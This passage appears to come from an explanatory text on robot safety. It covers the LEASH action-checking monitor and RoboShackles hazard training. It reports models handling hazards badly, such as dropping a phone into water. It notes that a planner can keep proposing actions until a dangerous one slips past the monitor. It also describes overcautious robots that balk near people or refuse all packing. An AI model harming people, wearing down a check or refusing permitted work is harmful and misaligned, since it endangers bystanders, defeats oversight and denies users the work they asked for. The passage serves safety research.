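A general-purpose model that controls a robot directly can also have an outside check. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave such models tasks with physical hazards. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Other tasks involved moving a cleaver around someone's arm and handing over a hot pan. *LEASH* also counted potential harm as failure, so a model failed if it carried a knife over a person's hand, even if nothing fell.

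LEASH checks the instruction before planning starts and each action before the robot carries it out. During a long movement, it also checks steps the robot may be unable to undo, such as pouring or opening the gripper. Each time, a separate model uses the current camera images to give a safety score, and the system blocks anything at or below a threshold. The planner and the checks share one written safety policy. In early trials, a general-purpose model needed about 20 seconds per check, which would add over three minutes to a task with ten checks. The researchers therefore switched to a faster type of model that only scores or chooses between options.

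This arrangement works better for plan C than a list of forbidden objects, because the check covers the whole scene, including Anna. But when LEASH rejects an action, the planner proposes another, and it may keep doing so until a dangerous one passes. If a check wrongly approved 5% of dangerous actions, and its errors were independent, there would be a 40% chance of it approving at least one of ten dangerous proposals.

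When Zhu and colleagues moved from simulation to a real robot, some models became too cautious with people present and had trouble working alongside them, although the same models had handled similar simulated scenes smoothly. A safety test in simulation may therefore poorly predict how useful the robot will be at a real table.

### Training against hazardous actions

Designers can also train the model that moves the robot to be cautious. This training requires examples of danger, but nobody can ethically film robots injuring people, so Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated the examples in *RoboShackles*. They started with real images of robot arms, used one model to add a hazard, and used another to produce a video of what might follow. The hazards include a knife near a hand, a fire, an electrical device in water and an object about to fall.

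The researchers trained a robot model on 6,000 of these clips and 6,000 ordinary demonstrations. It learned to copy the demonstration in ordinary scenes and to do nothing in hazardous ones. In a test on 1,200 new hazardous scenes, the model produced a movement in 98.92% of them before training and 9.67% afterwards.

Yin and colleagues count any movement above a small threshold as unsafe, so a model that never moved would get a perfect score. Also, no robot carries out the model's output in the test. A packing robot trained this way might stop as soon as it saw the knife beside Anna's hand and pack nothing, although plan A would let it pack seven items without touching the knife.
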